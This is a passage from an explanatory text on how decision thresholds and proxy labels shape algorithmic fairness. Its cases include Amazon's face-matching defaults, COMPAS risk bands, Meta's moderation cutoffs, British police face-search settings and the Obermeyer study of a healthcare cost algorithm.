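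In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition service at its default match settings (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The group built a database of 25,000 arrest photos and searched it for every member of Congress. The service wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

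Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the wrong cutoff. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson called 80% acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" and said the company guided police towards 95% or more. Wood (2018), writing for AWS in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, then raised the recommendation to 99%. The company also reran the test on a larger set of photos and reported no misidentifications. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* pointed out that in 2017 Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions for searching arrest photos with a cutoff of 85%.

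Amazon was right that a higher cutoff produces fewer false matches, but its advice could help only customers who found and followed it. The 80% setting applied unless a customer changed it.

The Washington County office seems to have used neither figure. Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017) described a system that returned up to five matches with a similarity above 50%. When Gizmodo later asked about the 99% recommendation, the office replied, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The Daily Herald reported that deputies received five possible matches for every search and did not see the scores. All five matches were therefore wrong whenever the person they were looking for wasn't in the database.

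*About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that Amazon helped design this arrangement and then defended it. The company said humans reviewed every lead and the police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". This trade is a judgement about how bad it is to miss a suspect compared with investigating an innocent person. Careful human review could make it reasonable, but that defence is less convincing when the reviewers can't see how weak a match is. Snow also noted that the office had started searching arrest photos without public debate, so residents had no say in the trade.

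AWS now bars police departments from using its face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to help identify or locate missing people. The default similarity threshold is still 80, but customers can change it to any value from 0 to 100, according to *CompareFaces*, AWS's documentation for one of the matching functions. For streaming video, the service raises any value below 80 to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*, so the default is also the minimum.

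AWS's *Rekognition face matching* maintains that Rekognition doesn't decide whether two faces match, because the customer sets the cutoff. It gives 95 as an example for identity checks and 80 for finding people in photos and videos. This account fits poorly with the output of CompareFaces, which by default puts faces that score at least 80 in a list called FaceMatches and the rest, without their similarity scores, in one called UnmatchedFaces. A customer who has never changed the setting therefore receives a face that scored 79 as unmatched and can't see how close it came.

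Large searches can still produce false matches at a stricter cutoff. AWS cites an outside test on high-quality identity photos in which the service, at a cutoff of 95, correctly separated at least 99.99988% of pairs of different people in each of six demographic groups. At the worst group's error rate, the ACLU's search, which involved about 13 million comparisons, would still produce about 16 false matches.

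### Risk bands in COMPAS

Courts that use COMPAS receive a label as well as a number, and the label depends on earlier decisions about the norm group and the boundaries between risk bands. The software compares the defendant's raw score with those of the norm group, a sample of people assessed previously, and reports which tenth of that group the defendant falls into. That tenth determines the band. Northpointe, the provider, set the bands for the risk of missing a court date at 1 to 4 for low, 5 to 7 for medium and 8 to 10 for high in *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009). The same boundaries were used in the dispute over reoffending scores, where ProPublica and its critics disagreed about whether the medium band should count as high risk.

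Northpointe explained that scores of 1 to 4 counted as low because they were clearly below average. The label therefore describes a person's rank, but a judge could easily read it as a probability of reoffending. When New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, studied people on probation, 16.9% of those rated low risk for reoffending were rearrested, compared with 32.7% of those rated medium and 53.8% of those rated high. Nearly half of the people rated high risk were therefore not rearrested. The bands also discard information, since rearrest rates ranged from 9.1% in the lowest tenth to 64.1% in the highest.

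The provider set the bands, but according to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, each agency chose the norm group when it configured the system, with guidance from the company. The options included jail populations, prison inmates, people under supervision in the community and a mixture of all three. Prisoners tend to score higher than people on probation, so the same answers put a defendant in a lower tenth when the comparison is with prisoners. An agency could move people from medium to low by switching groups, even though neither they nor the boundaries had changed. A judge can't tell from the word "medium" which group the agency chose.

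The US Federal Bureau of Prisons publishes such boundaries for its recidivism risk tool. *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism* starts the high band for general reoffending at 44 points for men and 50 for women. For violent reoffending, the high band starts at 31 for men and 26 for women. The tool scores men and women on separate scales, so comparing the cutoffs isn't enough to establish whether it is stricter with either. Prisoners who know their score can use the cutoffs to see how far they are from the next band.

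### Comment filters and age checks

A platform that builds its own software is both provider and deployer, so it can change a cutoff without any customer's agreement. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs automatic filters that hide comments likely to be hostile. Hateful comments surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta lowered the confidence required to hide a comment from 80% to 40% in several countries in the region, and then to 25% for Palestinians.

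If those confidence levels are calibrated probabilities, the 80% cutoff implies that hiding an innocent comment is four times as bad as leaving a hostile one up. The 25% cutoff implies that leaving the hostile comment up is three times as bad as hiding the innocent one. The relative weight of the two errors therefore changed by a factor of 12.

Meta justified the lower cutoff by saying that more of the comments from Palestinians broke its rules. This is a weak reason, because a calibrated score already reflects how common violations are. It would be stronger if the classifier had learned from peacetime comments and its scores were now too low. But a 25% cutoff would fit the old four-to-one ratio only if the true odds that a comment was hostile were 12 times as high as the score implied. If they weren't, Meta had decided that wrongly hiding comments mattered less in one place than in another.

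The Intercept (2023) also cited a Wall Street Journal finding that Meta had not been using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. So a Palestinian's comment could disappear at 25% confidence, while that classifier didn't check Hebrew comments at all.

Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, but an employee complained internally that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed", according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), the Journal story that revealed the dispute. Meta was more open about another setting that month, announcing in a blog post that it was temporarily changing the default for who could comment on some users' new public posts (Morris, 2023, *Facebook is changing its comment settings*).

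Meta also lowered its cutoffs for removing content. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation, found that this reduced the risk of harmful posts but made Meta more likely to remove legitimate ones, according to Today in the Markets' *Meta faces accusations over content moderation in Israel-Hamas conflict*. The change was meant to be temporary, but Meta had not restored the earlier levels by 11 December 2023. In January 2025 the company announced that its systems would need much higher confidence before taking posts down, but it gave no percentages.

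In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages and, when the estimate was uncertain, treat them as under 18 by default. It began introducing the system more widely in January 2026. Adults whom the system classifies as minors get a restricted version until they prove their age.

If 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system restricts 90 of them along with a tenth of the adults, half of the 180 people it restricts are adults. OpenAI could defend this by arguing that exposing a teenager to unsuitable material is much worse than making an adult verify their age. The cutoff for "unsure" implies how much worse. Restricting everyone with at least a 10% chance of being a minor treats missing a minor as nine times as bad as restricting an adult, while a 40% cutoff treats it as only 1.5 times as bad. Whatever the cutoff, the burden probably falls most on adults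 who use ChatGPT much as teenagers do, and an overall error rate would not show who they are.

### How often deployers change the default

There is little direct evidence on whether organisations keep the default cutoffs in software they buy. Employees whose company enrols them in a pension automatically tend to stay enrolled, but an organisation buying software may have engineers and lawyers to examine the settings. The survey by Flores and colleagues covers the habits of researchers, not those of deployers. Washington County is unusually well documented, but it is a single case, and it is evidence against the view that customers simply keep the defaults, because the sheriff's office replaced the 80% default with a looser rule and ignored the stricter recommendation.

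AWS could count how many customers rely on the default similarity cutoff by checking which CompareFaces requests leave the cutoff out. scikit-learn runs on its users' own computers, but researchers could search public code for programs that call predict and never set a cutoff. Neither count would distinguish the photo-album company that tested the default of 80 and kept it from the competitor that never checked it, so someone would have to ask both companies for their records.

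## A worked case: face-matching cutoffs in British policing

In 2024, Britain's police chiefs raised the cutoff on their national face-matching system because it produced too many false matches for women, Black people and the young. A month later they reversed the decision. Journalists have since seen internal documents about it, and a government laboratory has published error rates for five cutoffs, so outsiders can work out roughly what the police gained and who was harmed.

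### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos, which police take of people they detain. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings that forces run around 25,000 face searches a month. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Cognitec software bought by the Home Office compares it with the custody photos and gives each pair a similarity score. A trained operator examines the photos the software returns and passes any convincing match to an investigator, who should look for other evidence before acting.

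Two settings, the cutoff and the maximum number of photos to return, determine what the operator sees. As with Amazon's similarity scores, the only way to find out how many errors a given cutoff produces is to test it.

The software can usually find the right person without a cutoff. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes a test without a cutoff in which the correct custody photo came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But when the person isn't in the database, a search without a cutoff returns only wrong faces, as with the Washington County sheriff's searches. A cutoff is meant to make such searches return nothing, but if it is too high, it also hides correct matches with low scores.

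### What the laboratory found at each cutoff

The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from police cadets and agencies for actors and extras. It photographed them in the style of a custody photo, with a phone and with an ordinary camera, and nearly all also took selfies. It then added a portrait of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photos, split evenly between men and women and among Asian, Black and white people.

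It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits were in this database, and another 3,914 with the volunteer's portrait left out. The correct identification rate in the table is the share of the first set of searches that returned the right person, and the false positive rate is the share of the second set that returned anyone.

| Cutoff | Correct identifications | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white men |
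|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

Each step down the table adds fewer correct identifications and more false positives than the one before. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who aren't. Lowering the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 55 correct identifications and two false positives. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 16 correct identifications and 25 false positives, and going from 0.80 to 0.75 adds five correct identifications and 104 false positives. A force that knew these figures and still preferred 0.75 to 0.80 would be treating a missed identification as at least 21 times as bad as a false positive.

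The average also hides differences between groups. Lowering the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.80 gives the police 18 more correct identifications per 1,000 searches for white men, with no false positives in the test. For Black women, it gives them 14 more correct identifications per 1,000 searches, but 87 more searches return the wrong person. A cutoff of 0.80 looks favourable if most of the people the police search for are white men, as most people arrested in England and Wales are.

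A cutoff of 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the software then missed some groups more often than others. It still identified 98% of Asian volunteers, compared with 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers. Among men, it identified 99% of Asian volunteers and only 83% of Black volunteers. The strict cutoff therefore replaces a disparity in false positives with one in missed identifications. A false positive can make an innocent person a suspect, while a missed identification mainly harms the victim of a crime.

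The size of the disparity depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. At a cutoff of 0.80, false positives were about 100 times as common for Black women as for white women (9.9% against 0.1%). At 0.70, they were only about five times as common, but the gap had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. Judged by the ratio alone, the lowest cutoff would appear to be the fairest.

A false positive in these searches directly affects the person whose custody photo comes up, not the unknown person in the submitted picture, though the two are usually of the same ethnicity and gender. The laboratory therefore estimated who would wrongly appear as the top match if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. With no cutoff, white men would make up 47% of these wrong top matches and Black women 4%. With a cutoff of 0.70, the shares would be 29% and 9%, even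 though Black women account for about 1% of the arrests. The cutoff reduces wrong matches for every group, since only 13% of these searches would return anyone, but it reduces them least for the groups whose faces the software is worst at telling apart. The laboratory says that who the police search for can affect these shares more than bias in the software does.

The figures are a limited guide to real searches. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the 9.9% figure has a standard error of 2.6 points. At 0.90, no false positives turned up in 3,914 searches, but more searches might produce some.

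The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. At any given cutoff, false positives are therefore probably more common in real searches than in the table. If the real database resembles the arrest figures the laboratory used, it holds about 440 times as many photos of white men as the test database did, but only about six times as many of Black women. False positives could therefore rise much more steeply for white men than for Black women, and the real disparity might be much smaller than the one in the test.

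### The cutoff goes up and comes down

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office's own tests in 2022, before this test, had already found more false positives for women than for men. They report that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher cutoff, and the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

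The public found out in December 2025, when the Home Office published the test results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had found out only the week before, about 14 months after the police chiefs. The ICO's deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

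The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what cutoff the system now used. The Home Office did disclose that, at the setting in use, a search finds the right person over 99% of the time if that person is in the database. According to the laboratory's table, that rate is consistent with a cutoff of about 0.80 or lower, but not with 0.85. At 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the test database returned somebody else. The Home Office said the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

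In their documents, the police chiefs accept that the higher cutoff greatly reduced bias by race, age and gender. They justify reversing it by its effect on investigations. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of London's police use of face recognition, answered that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that false matches waste police time.

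The police have a point, because a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. But the fall in the share of searches with a potential match, from 56% to 14%, doesn't establish how many useful leads they lost, since it counts correct and incorrect matches together. If the cutoff had gone from 0.70 to 0.90, the police had searched for people in proportion to arrests, and their pictures had behaved like the test photos, the share would have fallen only to about 45%. The much larger fall could mean that real pictures score lower than the test photos, in which case the higher cutoff hid many correct matches. Or the original cutoff could have been below 0.70, in which case many of the lost leads were probably false. Police could find out by checking how many of the past leads that the higher cutoff would have removed were correct.

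The council could also have considered a cutoff in between. In the test, a cutoff of 0.85 eliminated more than 90% of the false positives that occurred at 0.80 and still found 97.4% of the people in the database. It might do worse on blurred pictures, but nothing in Wilding and Boffey's account suggests that the police tried it.

### Three meanings of "equitable"

To judge whether the software was fair, the laboratory had to define fairness. It considers a system equitable if its performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation isn't statistically significant, or if the variation is inconsequential for the people affected. Each of these criteria depends on a value judgement.

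Whether performance varies depends on which kind of error you count. At 0.90 there were no false positives, so the false positive rate did not vary, but the rate of correct identifications did. Someone who cares mainly about innocent people becoming suspects could reasonably call that cutoff fair, while someone who cares about equal service to victims might not.

Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on its size and on the number of volunteers tested. At a cutoff of 0.90, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. The laboratory did not count this seven-point gap as significant, because the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the laboratory's 5% limit. At 0.85, it judged the differences in false positives too small to assess as significant, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and rounded to 0.0% for white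 people. With more volunteers, the laboratory could have found the same gaps significant. Under this standard, a system is presumed fair until there is strong evidence against it. A body worried about discrimination might prefer to require the police to prove that the system is fair.

Whether a difference is inconsequential depends on what happens after the search. The laboratory left human review out of its test, so it couldn't measure whether differences were inconsequential, yet its glossary defines equitability by that condition alone. People may also disagree about what matters. An innocent woman will never know that an operator glanced at her photo and dismissed it, but she might still object if the software put her photo in front of the police far more often than other people's.

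The Home Office seems to judge the existing software and its replacement by different standards. It defends the existing software by saying that training and manual checks protect the public from the bias, which amounts to arguing that the differences between groups don't matter in practice. It recommends the replacement because it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", which is a statistical standard. The existing software would fail that standard at 0.80.

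### Whether human checks make up for the bias

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw. This is some evidence that the checks work. But nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match, and a force that doesn't record why someone became a suspect will have trouble recognising a wrongful arrest.

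The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the matter, and it reported in November 2026. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). In some cases officers had relied on a possible match without enough further checks. Forces didn't always record their searches, and some kept custody photos that they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

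These findings weaken the Home Office's defence, which depends on the checks being reliable. They don't show how often the checks fail, and a few careless cases among hundreds of thousands of searches could occur in a system that mostly works.

The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the cutoff rose in 2024. The two figures may not cover exactly the same searches, but the higher one is no evidence that police have returned to a strict cutoff.

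The ICO has been auditing police forces, and in August 2026 it called on them to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). The ICO found compliance "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, and asked for clearer senior responsibility, better training and better records of where images come from and who receives them. An auditor would need similar records to find out who approved a cutoff and on what evidence.

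### Live cameras

Live face recognition applies a cutoff to people who are not suspects. Cameras scan passers-by and compare each face with a watchlist, and a match above the cutoff alerts nearby officers. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's office for science research. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says the cameras wrongly identified him and officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He took the Metropolitan Police to court.

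London's police use software from the Japanese company NEC, which has a default cutoff of 0.6. An earlier test of it, published by the National Physical Laboratory in 2023, found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at 0.6, but at 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly more likely to be falsely matched. Lowering the cutoff by 0.02, which an officer might regard as fine-tuning, was therefore enough to produce a significant difference. The result at 0.6 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because false positives become rarer as the cutoff rises, which makes a difference between groups harder to detect.

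Each company's software scores matches on its own scale, so a cutoff of 0.6 in NEC's software is not necessarily laxer than one of 0.80 in the Police National Database. A force therefore can't use results for one product to decide where to set the cutoff on another. Essex Police, which has paused its live face recognition, used Corsight's software, which was tested separately in 2026.

Officials publish the cutoff for some live operations. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives a cutoff of 0.64 for cameras at the port of Holyhead, along with the watchlist size and the number of faces and alerts. In one three-day operation, the system checked 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 people and produced no alerts. That is about four million comparisons, whereas a single search of the Police National Database can involve 19 million, which is partly why lookalikes are a bigger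 problem in database searches.

There seems to be no good reason to keep the database's cutoff more secret than the port's. Someone on a watchlist might conceivably use a published cutoff to judge their chance of getting through a port unnoticed, but a suspect whose picture the police already have can do nothing with it.

### The replacement software and the proposed law

The Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's software with a product from Idemia as part of its new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this product as well. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in operation during 2026, but *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026), published in November, says that forces will be able to roll it out "from next year".

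The government has also changed how it describes the new software. In 2025 it said the software could be used "at settings with" no significant variation between groups, but by November 2026 it was describing the software as "without bias". The first description is more accurate because it mentions the settings. Cognitec's software also had a setting, 0.90, at which it produced no false positives for any group, but the police decided not to use it. If forces find that the new software returns too few leads at its fair settings, they will face the same choice.

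New legislation may change who makes that choice. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes a planned law on the use of face recognition by police and other public bodies, following a public consultation between December 2025 and February 2026. A new watchdog would monitor compliance and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force using the technology. Independent testing for bias by age, gender and race would be compulsory. Testing has some public support. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that 53% of people named accuracy among the most important factors in regulating police use, and 33% named safeguards against bias.

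Compulsory testing would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the police chiefs already had the test results. The November announcement doesn't mention cutoffs or who should set them. William Webster, the government's independent commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but asked who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked what the law itself would contain and what ministers would leave to a code of practice. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he published the statement on 17 November 2026.

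## Choosing what to predict: labels and proxies

The National Physical Laboratory could count the errors in its face-matching test because it knew who was in every photo. For most systems that sort people, the right answers aren't fully known. A hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, and a court wants to know which defendants will commit another crime, but nobody keeps a complete record of need or crime. Designers therefore train the model on something that is recorded, such as medical bills or arrests. The deployer's cutoff, however carefully set, then applies to predicted bills or arrests.

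### Constructs and their measurements

Social scientists use the word construct for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as teaching ability or the risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement. Measuring a construct requires picking something observable and assuming it is linked to the construct. A researcher who measures social status by income, for example, assumes that nothing else matters, and so ranks a wealthy artist with a low income low.

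Even measuring income takes assumptions. Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, calculated a claimant's monthly income from the pay they received in a one-month window, starting when they submitted their claim. Human Rights Watch found that the system could count £1,000 received on 30 March and another £1,000 received on 29 April as earnings of £2,000 a month. The claimant then got too little money because of when the window started.

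Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and three of them matter most for labels. A measurement has content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't also vary with things it shouldn't, such as race. It has predictive validity if it predicts other facts that should go with the construct and that the designers didn't use.

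None of these has a pass mark, and people may disagree about the construct itself. "Need" could mean being ill now, being likely to end up in hospital, or being likely to improve with help. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about such meanings openly, as questions of value, because those whom a system affects can't easily join an argument conducted in mathematics. (Some labels are themselves opinions, such as a moderator's view that a comment is hateful, and then it also matters whose opinion counts.)

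### Why ordinary tests miss a wrong label

Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the outcomes in records held back from training. The comparison uses the same label as the training did, so it can't reveal that the label is a poor one. Tests of fairness between groups have the same limitation, because error rates and calibration are also calculated on the assumption that the label is correct.

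In a hypothetical example, a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $1,600 on each chronic illness of a Black patient. A model predicts every patient's spending perfectly, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted spending is at least $8,000. White patients qualify with four illnesses, while Black patients need five. Because the model predicts its label, spending, without error, a test of calibration by race would not detect this disparity.

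More generally, if the recorded label is *a* times the real need, a cutoff of *t* on the label is a cutoff of *t/a* on need. When *a* differs between groups, a lender, hospital or court that believes it is applying one cutoff to everyone is applying a different cutoff on need to each group. More data or a better algorithm doesn't help, because a more accurate model of spending reproduces the difference in spending more closely.

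Comparing the model with a rival product can also be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crime. The agreement would look like confirmation, even though all the tools could share the same fault.

### Medical bills as a measure of illness

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose which patients to enrol. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

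*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Outsiders seldom see how such a product works, but these researchers had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending in the next.

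The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in death rates.

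The software predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration against the software's own label would have found almost no racial bias.

The two findings are consistent because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less in annual spending than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport, difficulty getting time off work, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

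The best-known number from this research is an estimate of how many Black patients the software left out. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures how far the cost score was from treating equally ill people equally, not the effect of retraining the model to predict illness.

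### Trying other labels on the same records

To test the effect of changing the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, each to predict a different label. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Their share of total costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
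|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a real model has to predict them from the previous year's claims. A hospital that cares only about total spending would lose by the change, because the patients its programme reached would account for about a quarter less of that spending.

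Total cost was the usual label, but it was not the best one available, even for a hospital that wanted to save money in the way these programmes can. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase some other kinds of spending. The table therefore includes a column for avoidable costs. On that measure, the model trained on total costs did no better than the one trained on illness, given the margin of error, and the model trained on avoidable costs did better than both. There were still reasonable grounds for predicting total cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the patients with the highest future bills might plausibly gain the most from help. The Society of Actuaries had also judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government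 agencies used similar models.

Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but they seem to have corrected the score little, if at all. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each level of the score. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as a small correction, but by their own statistical test the difference could easily be chance. If the hospital had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each level of the score, 26.9% would have been Black.

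The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the same patients, inputs and training process but tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a future version of the product.

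A large improvement such as the 84% figure was to be expected, because the new label included health and the teams judged it by counting chronic conditions. That count is also a proxy. It depends on diagnoses, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients get less care, the new label probably understates their needs too, though by less than the old one did. The blood tests in the original research are therefore a useful check, although they cover only patients who were tested.

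### Removal from home as a measure of danger to a child

In some systems, the organisation that uses the model also produces the label. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on calls to its child welfare hotline. The worker who takes a call decides whether to send an investigator. The tool computes a single risk score from hundreds of pieces of information the county holds about the people involved, including criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare services. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), county guidelines strongly encouraged workers to have the highest-scoring cases investigated.

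The county needs to know whether a child is in danger, but according to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the tool predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years. Officials decide who enters foster care, so the tool forecasts the behaviour of the child welfare system. In the training data, a child whose parents hurt her for years without anyone finding out has the same label as a child who was safe. Children whom the authorities removed by mistake also have the same label as those they rescued. If officials have been quicker to remove children from poor families than from richer ones with similar problems, the tool will learn to give poor families higher scores.

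The score can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Suppose two children are in equal danger, but the tool gives one a high score and the other a low one, and an investigator visits only the first child's family. She can recommend foster care only for children she knows about, so the first child is more likely to be in care two years later, and both scores will look accurate in the records.

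*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that the decisions the tool pointed to were racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. It also cites interviews with call screeners who knew little about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable and treated figuring it out as a kind of game. The overrides are encouraging, and contrast with the doctors' weak correction of the cost score. But a smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the workers were better than the tool at recognising danger. Showing that would require evidence from outside the child welfare system, such as hospital records of injuries.

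Allegheny County did more than most public bodies do before adopting such a tool. It held a competitive tender, commissioned an outside ethical review, and had both the process and its effects evaluated. The county says that community engagement was a priority and reports six meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) casts doubt on that claim. People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters answered that it used only data the county already owned. That answer addressed privacy, but parents might have cared more about which outcome the county intended to predict, and whether removing a child was a good measure of the danger she had been in. The stakeholders listed in one evaluation were mainly agency staff, service providers, foundations and advocacy groups, along with a family court judge.

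### Rearrest as a measure of reoffending

The COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. Jacobs and Wallach object that this definition includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. It also gives an arrest for a minor offence the same weight as an arrest for a serious assault, though a judge might weigh them differently.

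Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on recorded reoffending, which gave base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Police who were 31% more likely to catch a Black reoffender than a white one (51/39 ≈ 1.31) would produce this whole gap even if both groups reoffended equally often and there were no false arrests. Arrest records can't show whether this happened, so the true gap could be zero, smaller than the recorded one, or larger.

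The equal chance of reoffending that Northpointe cited in its defence was actually an equal chance of a recorded offence. If police catch Black reoffenders more often, then Black defendants are less likely to commit a new crime than white defendants with the same score, and the tool overstates their risk. The impossibility results still hold whenever recorded base rates differ, but some unknown part of that difference may come from policing.

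Using convictions instead of arrests as the label would remove many false arrests but miss even more crimes. It would also add the decisions of prosecutors, juries and judges to those of the police, so a designer who picks one of these labels is choosing which institutions' mistakes the model will learn.

### Five years as a measure of a lifetime

A label can also go wrong by covering too short a period. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has offered most livers donated after brain death to named patients on a national list. For most adults, the order depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list.

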